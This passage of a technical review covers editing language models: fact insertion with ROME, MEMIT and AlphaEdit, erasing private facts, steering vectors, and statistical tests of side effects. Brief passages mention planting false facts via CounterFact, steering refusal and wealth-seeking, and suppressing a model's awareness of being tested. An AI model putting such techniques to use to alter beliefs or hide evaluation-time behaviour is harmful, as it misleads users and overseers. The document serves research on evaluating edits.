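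Even after a successful edit, the model may not recall the new fact the way it recalls facts learned in training. Benz and colleagues changed Elon Musk's birthplace to Germany by editing layer 17, then checked which words ranked highest at each later layer. "Germany" was the top word by layer 24, whereas in the unedited model nothing related to South Africa reached the top ten before layer 39. This single example suggests that the edit inserts an answer early instead of revising the stored one.

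### AlphaEdit and its guarantee

MEMIT allows each edit to disturb other facts slightly, and over thousands of edits the disturbances add up. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, replaced the trade-off with a constraint. They compute the eigenvectors of $K_0K_0^\top$. Each eigenvalue measures how much the sampled keys use the corresponding direction. Collecting the directions with eigenvalues of zero as the columns of a matrix $U$ gives the projection $P = UU^\top$, which satisfies $PK_0 = 0$. If the editor multiplies every update by $P$, then

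$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0.$$

In the example above, if no other input used the second coordinate, the update (0, 1) would make the whole change without affecting any other input.

AlphaEdit chooses the update that minimises

$$\lVert (W+\Delta P)K_1 - V_1\rVert^2 + \lVert \Delta P K_p\rVert^2 + \lVert \Delta P\rVert^2,$$

where $K_p$ holds the keys of facts edited earlier and the last term keeps the update small. The solution is again a single formula:

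$$\Delta P = R K_1^\top P\left(K_pK_p^\top P + K_1K_1^\top P + I\right)^{-1}.$$

The guarantee is that every sampled key still gives the same output at the edited layer, which is weaker than a guarantee that the model behaves as before. Even this guarantee is approximate, because real eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero and Fang and colleagues treat anything up to 0.01 as zero. Inputs outside the sample may have keys that use the directions treated as free. The model's answer also depends on every token in the prompt, so protecting the key at the subject isn't enough if the edit changes the output at another token. Only a penalty protects earlier edits. Protecting more inputs also leaves less room for edits when their keys use new directions.

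Fang and colleagues made 2,000 edits in batches from CounterFact, a dataset of false statements to insert. In the table, efficacy is the percentage of edits after which the model gives the new object a higher probability than the old one. Specificity is the percentage of prompts about similar subjects that still get the original answer.

| Method | Llama 3 8B, efficacy | Llama 3 8B, specificity | GPT-J, efficacy | GPT-J, specificity |
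|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 7.9 | 89.5 | 16.2 | 83.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 83.3 | 46.6 | 92.2 | 43.4 |
| ROME | 64.4 | 49.4 | 57.5 | 52.1 |
| MEMIT | 65.7 | 51.6 | 98.6 | 63.6 |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 67.9 | 99.8 | 75.5 |

AlphaEdit was the best of these methods on every measure, but its specificity on Llama 3 still fell by more than 20 points, so the projection did not fully protect the similar subjects. On GPT-J, MEMIT inserted the facts almost as reliably as AlphaEdit, so the projection mainly helped there by reducing side effects.

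### Later tests of AlphaEdit

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, obtained nearly the same scores after 2,000 edits and then continued to 10,000. The table shows efficacy in percent.

| Model | Unedited | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11.2 | 97.5 | 48.2 | 47.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 7.8 | 99.3 | 49.0 | 69.4 |
| GPT2-XL | 22.1 | 99.5 | 49.2 | 48.5 |
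| GPT-J | 15.7 | 99.8 | 48.3 | 97.8 |

Efficacy compares two candidate answers, so a score near 50 is no better than guessing. Suresh and Hariharan suggest the edits may have used up the free directions. That would not explain how GPT-J recovered to 97.8 after 5,000 further edits, and they leave open whether the recovery is real or comes from a fault in the evaluation. The scores at 5,000 edits may also reflect such a fault, especially since four quite different models scored within a point of one another.

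Other tests also show damage at this scale. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, Llama 3 8B's score fell from about 0.6 to near 0.1 by 10,000 edits, and much of the decline came after the first 5,000. GPT-J's score started lower and fell less.

Even at 2,000 edits, the edited models produced incoherent text. The efficacy score can't detect this because it only compares probabilities. Suresh and Hariharan found a likely fault in the code that generates text. Replacing that code brought the unedited models closer to the published scores, but the edited models' text was still incoherent. The researchers could not establish whether the remaining problem came from the code or from the edits.

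AlphaEdit also doesn't work on every model. Its efficacy was 99.8% on Qwen2.5 3B but 45.3% on Gemma-2 2B. Gemma-2 rescales the output of each feed-forward block before adding it to the residual stream, while AlphaEdit depends on the output being added unchanged. This is a plausible explanation for the low score, but Suresh and Hariharan did not test it by adapting the method. Phi-3 also scored near 50% after editing, but it had done so before editing too, so that result is weak evidence about AlphaEdit.

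Park and Jo tested masked diffusion language models, which start with a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps. On one of these, LLaDA, AlphaEdit succeeded on 93% of edits when the new object was a single token and on 34% when it was four tokens long. MEMIT's success rate fell similarly, from 92% to 27%, so AlphaEdit's projection was not the cause. The editor had computed the target value with all the blanks empty, but the model has already filled in some of the other blanks by the time it predicts the last token of "Inter Miami". Computing the target with random subsets of the blanks filled in raised AlphaEdit's four-token score to 91%. The problem had been easy to miss on CounterFact because about 98% of its new objects are single tokens.

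### Does locating a fact show where to edit it?

Peter Hase, Mohit Bansal and colleagues found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) that the layers most involved in recalling a fact are not necessarily the most effective ones to edit. This challenges the assumption behind locate-then-edit methods that the best place to change a fact is where the model recalls it. Tracing measures which activations can restore the old answer, but an edit has to produce a new one, which it can do from any layer whose output still reaches the final prediction.

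Park and Jo moved a four-layer edit through each model and correlated its success with the strength of tracing at the same depth. The rank correlation was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, another masked diffusion model. Noisy tracing probably doesn't explain Dream's result, because two other ways of locating facts agreed with tracing almost perfectly (0.98 each). Instead, edits to Dream continued to work well in later layers, where tracing found little. When many layers are about equally good to edit, their ranking means little, so a low correlation doesn't imply that tracing pointed to a bad layer.

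Tracing can also identify the wrong token. In DiffuGPT, a smaller diffusion model, the effect was strongest at the first token of the subject, but edits there succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 91% at the last token.

The traced layer also depends on the prompt's wording. Benz and colleagues traced the Eiffel Tower's location in GPT2-XL with three prompts. The strongest layer was 16 for "is in the middle of", 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and 20 for "remains the most iconic structure in". For the Space Needle in Seattle, it was 18 with one wording and 14 with another. These are a few hand-picked prompts, and tracing over a window of layers is imprecise. Still, two editors using different prompts could easily choose different layers.

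So tracing helps narrow the search, but the editor should choose the final layer by trying edits on validation data, as with activation edits. Park and Jo did this for every model, and the best layer windows for their four main models started between layer 1 and layer 7.

In some newer models, it is easier to tell where to make an edit. These models use the last few tokens of the input to look up stored vectors in a large table, separate from the rest of the network. *EngramEdit* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2026) edits only this table. It computes a target and solves a least-squares problem, much as MEMIT does, but with a larger penalty for changing entries that many inputs use. On CounterFact, the edits succeeded 99.5% of the time, and specificity fell only from 86.8 to 85.2.

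Fine-tuning the table entries for the subject gave the same specificity and nearly the same efficacy, which suggests that side effects were low largely because of where the edit was made. But fine-tuning carried over to only 59.1% of paraphrases, compared with 97.0% for EngramEdit, which computed its changes from several wordings of each fact. Specificity on ZsRE, a question-answering dataset, fell somewhat more, from 41.6 to 38.3.

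### Editing a part of the model's own weights

Locate-then-edit adds something new to a weight matrix without establishing what the matrix already does. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, start from the existing weights. Their method, developed at the interpretability company Goodfire, is called adversarial parameter decomposition. It rewrites each matrix as a sum of simple parts, plus a small remainder:

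$$W = \sum_c U_c V_c^\top + \text{remainder}.$$

Each part measures how much of its read direction $V_c$ is present in the input and adds that amount of its write direction $U_c$ to the output.

Any matrix has many such decompositions, so training searches for one in which each input needs only a few parts. An auxiliary network gives every part an importance $g$ between 0 and 1 for each token. Training then multiplies the part by a factor between $g$ and 1, so a part with an importance of 1 stays intact and a part with an importance of 0 can have any factor from 0 to 1. The model's output must stay nearly the same. The adversary is a search for the permitted factors that change the output most. If the output stays nearly the same even with those factors, the parts marked as unimportant can be removed in any combination.

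One example shows why random or all-or-nothing removal is too weak a test. On "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Searching without the adversary, Braun and colleagues found six parts that raised this to 0.895 on their own. When the adversary set how much of each remaining part to keep, the probability fell below 0.0005. A search that included the adversary kept 150 parts, and the worst-case probability was 0.443. An editor who relied on the six parts would have badly underestimated how much of the model was involved.

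Braun and colleagues decomposed a four-layer model with 67 million parameters and used the result to make one edit by hand. They wanted the model to complete every emoticon as a surprised face, such as ":o". A colon has many other uses, so a rule that always puts "o" after a colon would not work. They found a part that responds to the first character of an emoticon but not to the same character elsewhere, and pointed its write direction at the token "o". Changing $U_c$ to $U_c'$ changes the output of the matrix on an input $x$ by

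$$(U_c' - U_c)\,(V_c^\top x),$$

which is zero whenever the part doesn't respond. A ROME update has the same form, a write direction times a read direction, but it computes its read direction from the key of the new fact. Here the read direction was already in the model.

The edit made "o" much more likely after the start of an emoticon. To measure side effects, Braun and colleagues compared the next-token probabilities of the original and edited models on the 20 tokens either side of each place where the part mattered, and on text from the whole dataset where it did not. They also trained LoRA adapters, small additions to the same matrix, to produce "o" without changing the predictions on the surrounding tokens. Compared with the manual edit, an adapter trained on 10 examples had a better trade-off between the intended change and side effects on the surrounding tokens, but a worse one on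 the wider text. An adapter trained on 947 examples had a better trade-off than the manual edit on both.

The edit was therefore no more selective than ordinary training with enough data. Braun and colleagues also say they cherry-picked the task because the model had a few parts devoted to emoticons. They think the method is promising when labelled examples are scarce or when someone needs to understand what an edit does. One possible improvement is to choose a write direction that avoids disturbing the layer between the edited layer and the output.

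### Erasing private facts with a sparse autoencoder

SAE features belong to activation space, so an editor who wants a permanent change has to translate them into weights. Chen and colleagues did this for erasure with a method called FeatureErase. They first fine-tuned two Gemma-2 models on 1,500 invented private facts, such as a person's social security number, with six wordings of the question for each. They then tried to remove the facts as follows:

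1. Run the model on a private fact and select the SAE features that respond most strongly.
2. Convert each feature back into a pattern over the neurons of the feed-forward block.
3. Set the weights in the second matrix of that block to zero wherever the pattern exceeds a threshold.

The comparison method finds neurons associated with the fact and sets each neuron's whole column of weights to zero. The scores are approximate and apply to both models.

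| Measure | FeatureErase | Removing neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Fails to give the private fact | 0.8 | 0.65 |
| Fails when the question has a new wording | 0.7 | 0.25 |
| Answers unrelated questions correctly | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Relative change in perplexity | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The neuron method erased facts poorly, since rewording the question recovered about three-quarters of them. It also left the model unable to answer most unrelated questions. FeatureErase did clearly better in both respects, probably because it removes individual weights instead of whole columns. But the model edited with FeatureErase still got about three in ten unrelated questions wrong, though it may have got some of those wrong before the edit.

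The result is also too weak to protect real private data, because about 20% of the facts survived under the original wording and about 30% under a new one. FeatureErase has no guarantee like LEACE's. The test facts were added by fine-tuning, and facts from a model's original training may be harder to remove. Chen and colleagues describe their translation from features to weights as suboptimal, and so far it can delete a fact but not replace it.

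## Testing that the edit has the intended effect

To test whether an edit works, researchers try it on new inputs, vary its strength, both add and remove the feature, and compare the result with simpler ways of changing the model's behavior. They also run control edits to check that the chosen feature is responsible for the change.

### New inputs

Anyone who tunes an edit's strength or sweeps over layers needs to measure the effect again on inputs they did not use for the choice. Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, steered three models' answers to moral dilemmas towards different ethical theories. Three steering settings passed their test of usefulness on the four dilemmas used to set up the experiment, raising the intended score by about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, but all three slightly lowered it on eight new dilemmas.

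The new inputs should also be different enough that memorised examples don't help. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) studied hierarchies such as the one from Tokyo up through Japan and Eastern Asia to Asia. They fitted their mapping from places to larger regions on Europe, the Americas and Oceania, then tested it on Asia and Africa.

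### Strengths in both directions

In a dose-response test, the editor applies the vector at many strengths, positive and negative. If the vector controls a trait, the trait should increase steadily with strength, at least until the text becomes incoherent.

Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, show why the negative strengths matter. They built difference-of-means vectors for traits such as wealth-seeking, refusal and truthfulness in single attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention block. They kept vectors that distinguished texts with the trait from texts without it, usually with an AUROC of at least 0.85. They applied each vector at more than 40 strengths between −200 and 200, discarding any strength that degraded the answers.

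Some of these vectors had the opposite of the intended effect. In Qwen 2.5 14B, one vector detected wealth-seeking with an AUROC of 0.97, but wealth-seeking fell steadily as the strength rose, giving a rank correlation of −1. Someone who tried only positive strengths would have concluded that the vector was useless, when subtracting it would have worked. Torop and colleagues collected three inverted vectors for each of 15 combinations of model and trait. They looked for the strongest cases, so the study shows that such vectors exist but not how common they are.

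The right sign can often be predicted without generating any text. The researchers steered one head and checked whether activations at later heads that detect the same trait moved towards the trait or away from it. This check correctly classified 82% of 90 vectors as inverted or not; half of them were inverted. They then applied it to inference-time intervention, an established method that steers the heads that best detect a trait, all with the same sign. Reversing the steering direction at the heads that appeared inverted improved the results in 27 of 30 experiments, by 0.9% to 138%.

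### Adding and removing the feature

*Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer* (Song, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) defines sufficiency, necessity and specificity as tests that an editor can run. Let $Y$ be 1 if the model shows the behaviour and 0 otherwise, and let $\Delta^{+}$ and $\Delta^{-}$ be the changes that strengthen and suppress the feature.

- A feature is sufficient if strengthening it produces the behaviour where it is usually missing: $\mathbb{E}[Y(do(h := h + \Delta^{+})) - Y] > 0$.
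- It is necessary if suppressing it removes the behaviour where it is usually present: $\mathbb{E}[Y(do(h := h + \Delta^{-})) - Y] < 0$.
- It is specific if control features do not have the same effects.

"Necessary" and "sufficient" are weaker claims here than in logic, because each holds only for the inputs and edit strengths tested. A feature can also be sufficient without being necessary if the network has another route to the same answer.

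Song and colleagues studied why models are worse at mathematics in some languages than in English. They looked for sparse-autoencoder features in Gemma-2 9B that were prominent when the model solved a problem in English but not when it failed the same problem in another language. The table shows the model's accuracy, in percent, on 311 problems, and each column uses the features chosen for that language.

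| Test | Thai | Korean | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems in that language, no edit | 48.2 | 49.2 | 48.2 |
| Chosen features strengthened | 49.2 | 52.4 | 51.8 |
| Random features strengthened | 47.8 | 46.8 | 52.3 |
| Problems in English, no edit | 56.9 | 56.9 | 56.9 |
| Chosen features suppressed | 54.0 | 50.2 | 52.1 |
| Random features suppressed | 55.2 | 55.1 | 55.5 |

The evidence that the chosen features are necessary is fairly good, because suppressing them lowered scores by 4.8 points on average, compared with 1.7 for random features. The evidence that they are sufficient is weaker. The gain in Thai amounts to three problems, and in Vietnamese random features did slightly better than the chosen ones. The researchers selected features using the model's right and wrong answers on the benchmark itself, which may have inflated the gains.

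### Comparison with prompting and fine-tuning

Prompting can also change a model's behaviour. In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) tried to make four models mention simple topics such as coffee or chess. They found that edits based on interpretability methods often made the text less coherent and did worse than a prompt.

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, made such baselines standard. They used 500 concepts for each of two layers in two Gemma-2 models. The training data for each concept had 72 responses that included it and 72 that did not. A judge model gave each steered response three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the user's instruction, and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the ratings, so a response that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge fluently but ignores the question scores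 0. They chose the steering strength on half of the instructions and tested it on the other half.

Prompting performed best, followed by fine-tuning. The only steering method competitive with them was ReFT-r1, a vector that Wu and colleagues trained both to detect the concept and to produce it. Difference of means was among the best methods for detecting concepts but much worse at steering.

Later work has narrowed the gap. *Steering LLMs?* matched sparse-autoencoder features to the topic tags on Stack Exchange posts, kept those with high output scores, and chose a separate strength for each. Steering with these features worked almost as well as LoRA fine-tuning but still less well than prompting. The paper argues that prompting can seem an unfair baseline because developers train these models to follow instructions. That is a good reason not to treat a low score as a failure of interpretability,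 but prompting still works better for someone who only wants the behaviour.

Prompting the model is useful even to a researcher who isn't trying to control it, because it helps check the measure. If a prompt changes the score but the edit doesn't, the measure evidently works and the problem is with the edit. If neither changes the score, the measure may be insensitive.

### Random directions

Control edits test other explanations for an effect:

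| Control | Rival explanation |
|---|---|
| Random direction of equal length | Any disturbance of this size would do the same |
| Vector built from shuffled labels | The same examples and method would do the same whatever the labels |
| Constant added to one answer's score | The edit only makes that answer more likely |
| Vector for a competing concept | The edit works through something the two concepts share |

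Sakata and colleagues report the random control beside every model's result. To move Paris from France to Germany, they change its activation at every layer by

$$h := h + \beta\lVert h\rVert\,(v_{\text{Germany}} - v_{\text{France}}).$$

The edit succeeds if the model then gives Germany a higher probability than France. The control replaces the difference between the two vectors with a random vector of the same length, and keeps the same test cases, layers and $\beta$. The table shows the percentage of edits that succeeded, averaged over hierarchies of places, people, organisations, organisms and research topics.

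| Model | Chosen direction | Random direction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 57% | 0.34% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56% | 0.14% |
| Qwen3 8B | 47% | 0.12% |
| Qwen3 14B | 35% | 1.36% |

The size of the disturbance clearly doesn't explain the effect, but a random direction is a weak control. In the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B, a random direction typically has a cosine of only about $1/\sqrt{4096} = 1/64$ with any given direction, so it barely changes any particular feature. Having a larger effect than a random direction shows that the edit's direction matters, but not which concept it represents.

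The definition of success is also lenient, because Germany only has to rank above France. In a related test on Llama 3.1 8B, the intended answer ranked first among all the choices in 31.1% of cases after the edit, up from 1.0% before.

The same study tested whether changing a city's country also changes its region and continent, as someone correcting a fact would want. After an edit that changed Tiberias's country from Israel to Morocco, the model also ranked Northern Africa above Western Asia and Africa above Asia. Across all the edits in Llama 3.1 8B that should have changed all three, the model ranked the new country above the old one in 30% of cases, the new region above the old one in 56%, and the new continent above the old one in 63%. So in at least 33% of cases, the edit changed the city's continent but not its country.

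### Shuffled labels and answer bias

Steering can appear to repair a model's reasoning when it only pushes the model towards one answer. Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct pairs of statements and asked whether the first implied the second ("entailment") or ruled it out ("contradiction"). The model almost always answered "entailment", so it solved nearly all the entailment problems and none of the 4,957 contradictions. For example, it answered that "Alice is married to Bob" implies "Alice is married to Alice".

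The researchers subtracted the average activation on failures from the average on successes and added the difference at a late layer. Steering only the contradiction problems raised accuracy on them from 0 to 100%. Other problems showed no side effects, but only because the researchers had not steered them. When they then steered 500 entailment problems, accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4%, and the model wrongly answered "contradiction" on 298 of them.

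Two other results suggest that this collapse came from a simple bias towards one label, rather than from the model becoming too quick to see contradictions, which would still be a change in its reasoning. First, adding a constant to the score of the word "contradiction" gave the same accuracy as steering on these problems and on three other reasoning datasets. Second, the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and steering only the answer word produced the full 100%, while steering only the reasoning repaired nothing.

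Yuan and Vlachos also built a vector after randomly shuffling which examples counted as successes and failures. It raised accuracy on contradictions to 100% as well, although random directions of equal length did nothing. The improvement therefore didn't depend on knowing which answers were right. They attribute this to nearly all the successes being entailments and nearly all the failures contradictions, but a thorough shuffle should have mixed the two. Rescaling every vector to a fixed length, as they did, may also explain the result. Shuffling leaves a small chance difference between the average activations of the two groups, which tends to lie along the directions in which activations vary most, and rescaling would make it as large as a real difference.

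The full test covers one small model, since the other model they steered on these entailment problems got most of them wrong to begin with. The paper also gives conflicting results for weaker strengths, so a smaller dose might have done less damage. Still, the tests are cheap, and the researchers recommend them as a checklist for claims about steering:

1. Apply the vector without restriction to related tasks that the model already gets at least 95% right, and check that accuracy holds up.
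2. Report side effects both when steering only the problems that need it and when steering everything.
3. Compare how often the model gives each answer before and after steering.
4. Compare the vector with a constant added directly to the answer's score.
5. Where the weights are available, measure the cosine between the vector and the output directions for the answer words.

### Vectors for a competing concept

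A vector named after one concept may control a broader category. For example, a vector for Kantian ethics might make a model's answers more Kantian by encouraging ethical reasoning of every kind. Comparing it with a random direction wouldn't reveal this, so Xu and Sun compared it with a vector for act utilitarianism, which judges an act by the welfare it produces rather than by the rule it follows, as Kantian ethics does.

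They built each vector from the difference between the model's activations when told to apply the theory and when told only to give a decision with reasons. An evaluator model scored every answer for both theories. If $Y_K(v_U)$ is the Kantian score under the utilitarian vector, and so on, specificity is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\,Y_K(v_K) - Y_K(v_U) + Y_U(v_U) - Y_U(v_K)\,\right].$$

If both vectors raise the Kantian score by 0.2 and leave the utilitarian score unchanged, the Kantian vector seems to work when compared with the unsteered model, but its specificity is zero.

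A difference that is not statistically significant may only mean there is too little data. Xu and Sun instead fixed a margin of 1/12 (about 0.083) as the smallest useful difference and tested whether the upper 95% bound on specificity fell below it. The table shows the results on 32 new dilemmas. Prompts that name each theory serve as the positive control.

| Model | Prompting | Steering | Upper bound for steering |
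|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.81 | 0.021 | 0.035 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.90 | 0.012 | 0.028 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.97 | 0.001 | 0.012 |

The two vectors were interchangeable by this standard. They also produced identical text in 5% to 33% of cases, depending on the model, and this evidence doesn't rely on the evaluator.

The geometry helps explain why. We can write the vectors as $v_K = s + d$ and $v_U = s - d$, where $s$ is what they share and $d$ is what distinguishes the theories. If the vectors have equal length and cosine $c$, then $d$ accounts for $(1-c)/2$ of the squared length of each. The cosines were between 0.85 and 0.90, so $d$ accounted for only about 5 to 8%. The shared part pointed in much the same direction as a vector for applying an unspecified ethical framework.

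The weakness of this experiment is that the vectors had little effect at the strengths used. In 14 of 15 comparisons, their total effect on the two scores was itself below 1/12, and two vectors that do almost nothing are bound to look alike. Results at higher strengths were less clear. When the researchers used the full difference that the instructions make to the activations, only the Llama pair was clearly below the margin. At twice that size, the OLMo pair reached 0.14, although both vectors lowered the utilitarian score and at least one damaged the quality of the answers.

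Vectors for optimistic and pessimistic tone did pass the test at twice full size, with a specificity of 0.22 to 0.28 in all three models. Their cosine similarity was only 0.2 to 0.5, so they had much less in common. Xu and Sun suggest that vectors that suppress a model's awareness of being tested could have the same problem, since their effect may come from something test awareness shares with related traits.

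An editor can reduce the problem by comparing the two theories with each other instead of comparing each with a neutral instruction. At higher strengths, the resulting direction produced 25% to 40% as much separation as prompting, without damaging the answers unacceptably.

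## Measuring what else the edit changed

Tests can show that any change an edit made to specific, named behaviours was smaller than a margin chosen beforehand, but no test can prove that the edit changed nothing else.

### Why "no significant drop" is weak evidence

Suppose a model answers 80% of 1,000 general-knowledge questions correctly before an edit. The standard error of that score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{1000}} \approx 0.013,$$

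or 1.3 points. If the editor tests the edited model on a fresh set of 1,000 questions, both scores contain an error of this size, and the difference between them has a standard error of about 1.8 points. A drop must then reach about 3.5 points to count as significant at the usual 5% level. If the edit really lowered accuracy by 2 points, the test would miss it about four times in five.

A paired comparison does better. The editor asks both models the same questions and counts the answers that changed. If $b$ is the share of questions that only the original model gets right, and $c$ is the share that only the edited model gets right, the drop is $b - c$ and its standard error is

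$$\sqrt{\frac{b + c - (b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

Suppose that on 1,000 questions, the edited model loses 30 correct answers and gains 20, so its accuracy drops by 1 point. Comparing the two models question by question gives this drop a standard error of 0.7 points instead of 1.8, because the 950 questions on which they got the same result no longer add noise. The counts also show that the edit changed the result on 50 questions, which can't be seen from the 1-point drop alone.

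To show that any change in accuracy is small, the editor needs an equivalence test, because even a paired test that finds no drop does not rule one out. The editor fixes a margin $\delta$, the largest change they would accept, and has to reject two hypotheses: that true accuracy fell by $\delta$ or more, and that it rose by $\delta$ or more. They can do this by checking that the 90% confidence interval for the change lies entirely between $-\delta$ and $\delta$.

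In the example, the interval for the drop runs from −0.2 to 2.2 points, so the edit passes with a margin of 3 points and fails with a margin of 2. With 4,000 questions and the same proportions, the interval would narrow to between 0.4 and 1.6 points. The drop would then be statistically significant, but the edit would pass with a margin of 2 points because the harm it does, though real, is smaller than the margin. The editor has to set the margin before seeing the interval, since anyone who has seen it can choose a margin large enough for the edit to pass.

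Long lists of behaviours create a further problem. If an editor runs 66 tests at the 5% level and the edit affected nothing, they should still expect about three false alarms. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is 97%. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false alarms among the changes an editor reports. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies

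$$p_{(i)} \le 0.05\,\frac{i}{m}.$$

The editor finds the largest p-value that is at or below its limit, then reports that change and every change with a smaller p-value. For five p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.028, 0.045 and 0.30, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the editor reports the first three changes. Without this correction, the limit would be 0.05 for every change, and the editor would also have reported the fourth.

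This correction makes it harder to report a change, so it doesn't help show that an edit is harmless. Equivalence tests need no correction when the claim is that every behaviour on the list stayed within its margin, because the edit has to pass all of them. They do need one when someone picks out the behaviours that passed and calls only those safe, since some may have passed by luck.

### Completeness and selectivity

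Benchmarks measure side effects in a model's answers, but Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Reliability of Causal Probing Methods*, look for them in the activations. They train one probe to read the property that the edit targets and another to read a property that it should leave alone. They train both probes on data that was not used to build the edit and in which the two properties are uncorrelated, so neither probe can rely on the other's property.

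Each probe gives a probability for every value of its property. To compare two sets of probabilities, Canby and colleagues use the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences:

$$d(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_z |P(z) - Q(z)|.$$

Completeness measures how close the target property comes to its goal. If the edit should change the property to a new value, the goal $P^*$ gives that value a probability of 1, and

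$$C = 1 - d(\hat P, P^*),$$

where $\hat P$ is the probe's reading after the edit. If the edit should erase a property with $k$ values, the goal is the uniform distribution $U$, and a scaling factor keeps the score between 0 and 1:

$$C = 1 - \frac{k}{k-1}\,d(\hat P, U).$$

Selectivity compares the other property before the edit ($Q$) and after it ($\hat Q$), and divides by the largest change that was possible:

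$$S = 1 - \frac{d(\hat Q, Q)}{m}, \qquad m = \max(1 - \min Q,\; \max Q).$$

The overall score, reliability, is the harmonic mean, $R = 2CS/(C+S)$.

For example, an edit might be meant to make a singular subject plural. After the edit, the first probe gives "plural" a probability of 0.9, so completeness is 0.9. The second probe predicts whether another noun in the sentence is singular or plural, and its probabilities shift from (0.8, 0.2) to (0.6, 0.4). That is a distance of 0.2 out of a possible 0.8, so selectivity is 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75, and reliability is 0.82. An edit that did nothing would have perfect selectivity but a reliability near zero, whereas it would score about 50 out of 100 on RAVEL's simple average.

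Canby and colleagues tested this kind of edit on the last layer of BERT, using sentences such as "the girl with the keys locks the door", where the verb should agree with "girl", not "keys". The table shows each method at the strength that gave it the highest reliability.

| Method | Goal | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep (linear) | Change the number | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
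| FGSM (one gradient step against a probe) | Change the number | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| PGD (many gradient steps) | Change the number | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP (linear) | Erase the number | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE (linear) | Erase the number | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

AlterRep's reliability should be 0.88 based on the other two columns, but AlterRep ranks first either way. As the edits grew stronger, completeness generally rose and selectivity fell.

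The low completeness of erasure is harder to interpret. AlterRep uses the same linear classifiers as INLP but also pushes the activation to the other side of them. Canby and colleagues suggest that erasure itself is the problem, because a subject like "girl" always has number in an English sentence, so an erased activation resembles nothing the model produces. It also resembles nothing in the probe's training data, so the probe's confident readings may come from the unfamiliarity of the input rather than from leftover number information that the model could use.

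Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, applied the same scores to newer models. Their method, HDMI, computes the edit without a probe by following the gradient that raises the score of the wanted next word and lowers the score of the unwanted one. On subject–verb agreement in Llama 3 8B, HDMI had a completeness of 0.94 and a selectivity of 0.81, compared with 0.95 and 0.65 for AlterRep. On one task about questions with a missing subject, HDMI's selectivity was 0.47, while FGSM had perfect selectivity and a completeness of 0.92.

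An edit can also score perfectly on selectivity because the test is too easy. On a task about reflexive pronouns, all four methods that Khorasani and colleagues compared scored 1.0 for selectivity in both models. The edits were supposed to preserve the type of the most recent preposition, and if the sentences hardly varied in their prepositions, no edit could have failed. Both studies measure only one property besides the edited one, so a high score doesn't show that the edit left any others unchanged.

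### Steering one behaviour and measuring 66 others

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, defined a much longer list of 67 behaviours, such as showing empathy, asking for clarification and adding security checks to code. They built a difference-of-means vector for each behaviour in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. They kept the vectors that reliably changed the behaviour they were built for, which left 52 in each Gemma model and 47 in Qwen2.5-7B.

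They tested every vector on 96 prompts from six settings, including coding, emotional support and borderline-harmful requests, because a behaviour can only change where it has a chance to appear. For each prompt they applied five strengths, within a range that kept the text coherent, and generated four answers at each. A judge model scored every answer for all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4. If $\hat\beta_{ijp}$ is the slope of behaviour $j$'s score against the strength of vector $i$ on prompt $p$, and $w_i$ is the width of the range of strengths, the side effect is

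$$\Delta_{ij} = w_i \times \frac{1}{96}\sum_p \hat\beta_{ijp}.$$

These values form a cross-effect matrix, with a row for each vector and a column for each behaviour. Filling it took about 128,000 answers per model.

After a Benjamini–Hochberg correction, 33% of the pairs in Gemma-3-4B showed a significant side effect, as did 49% and 50% in the other two models. A typical vector therefore changed between 22 and 33 other behaviours. The median significant change was 0.20 to 0.25 points. The largest was a 1.09-point rise in Gemma-3-4B's initiative (how often it offers unrequested suggestions) when the model was steered to explain its policies clearly.

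Random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the normal strength, so these effects don't come from disturbing the model alone. That control was small and used a single random seed. Ong and colleagues treat all non-significant entries as zero, but the test could typically detect only changes of at least 0.10 to 0.12, so the true number of side effects may be higher.

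About 64% of the matrix's variance lies along one axis, which runs from elaborate answers to terse ones. A vector that encourages initiative also tends to produce more examples and explanation, and fewer short answers. Differences in length explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, which suggests that the judge was not merely rewarding length. When the researchers removed this axis, about half of the significant effects remained largely unchanged.

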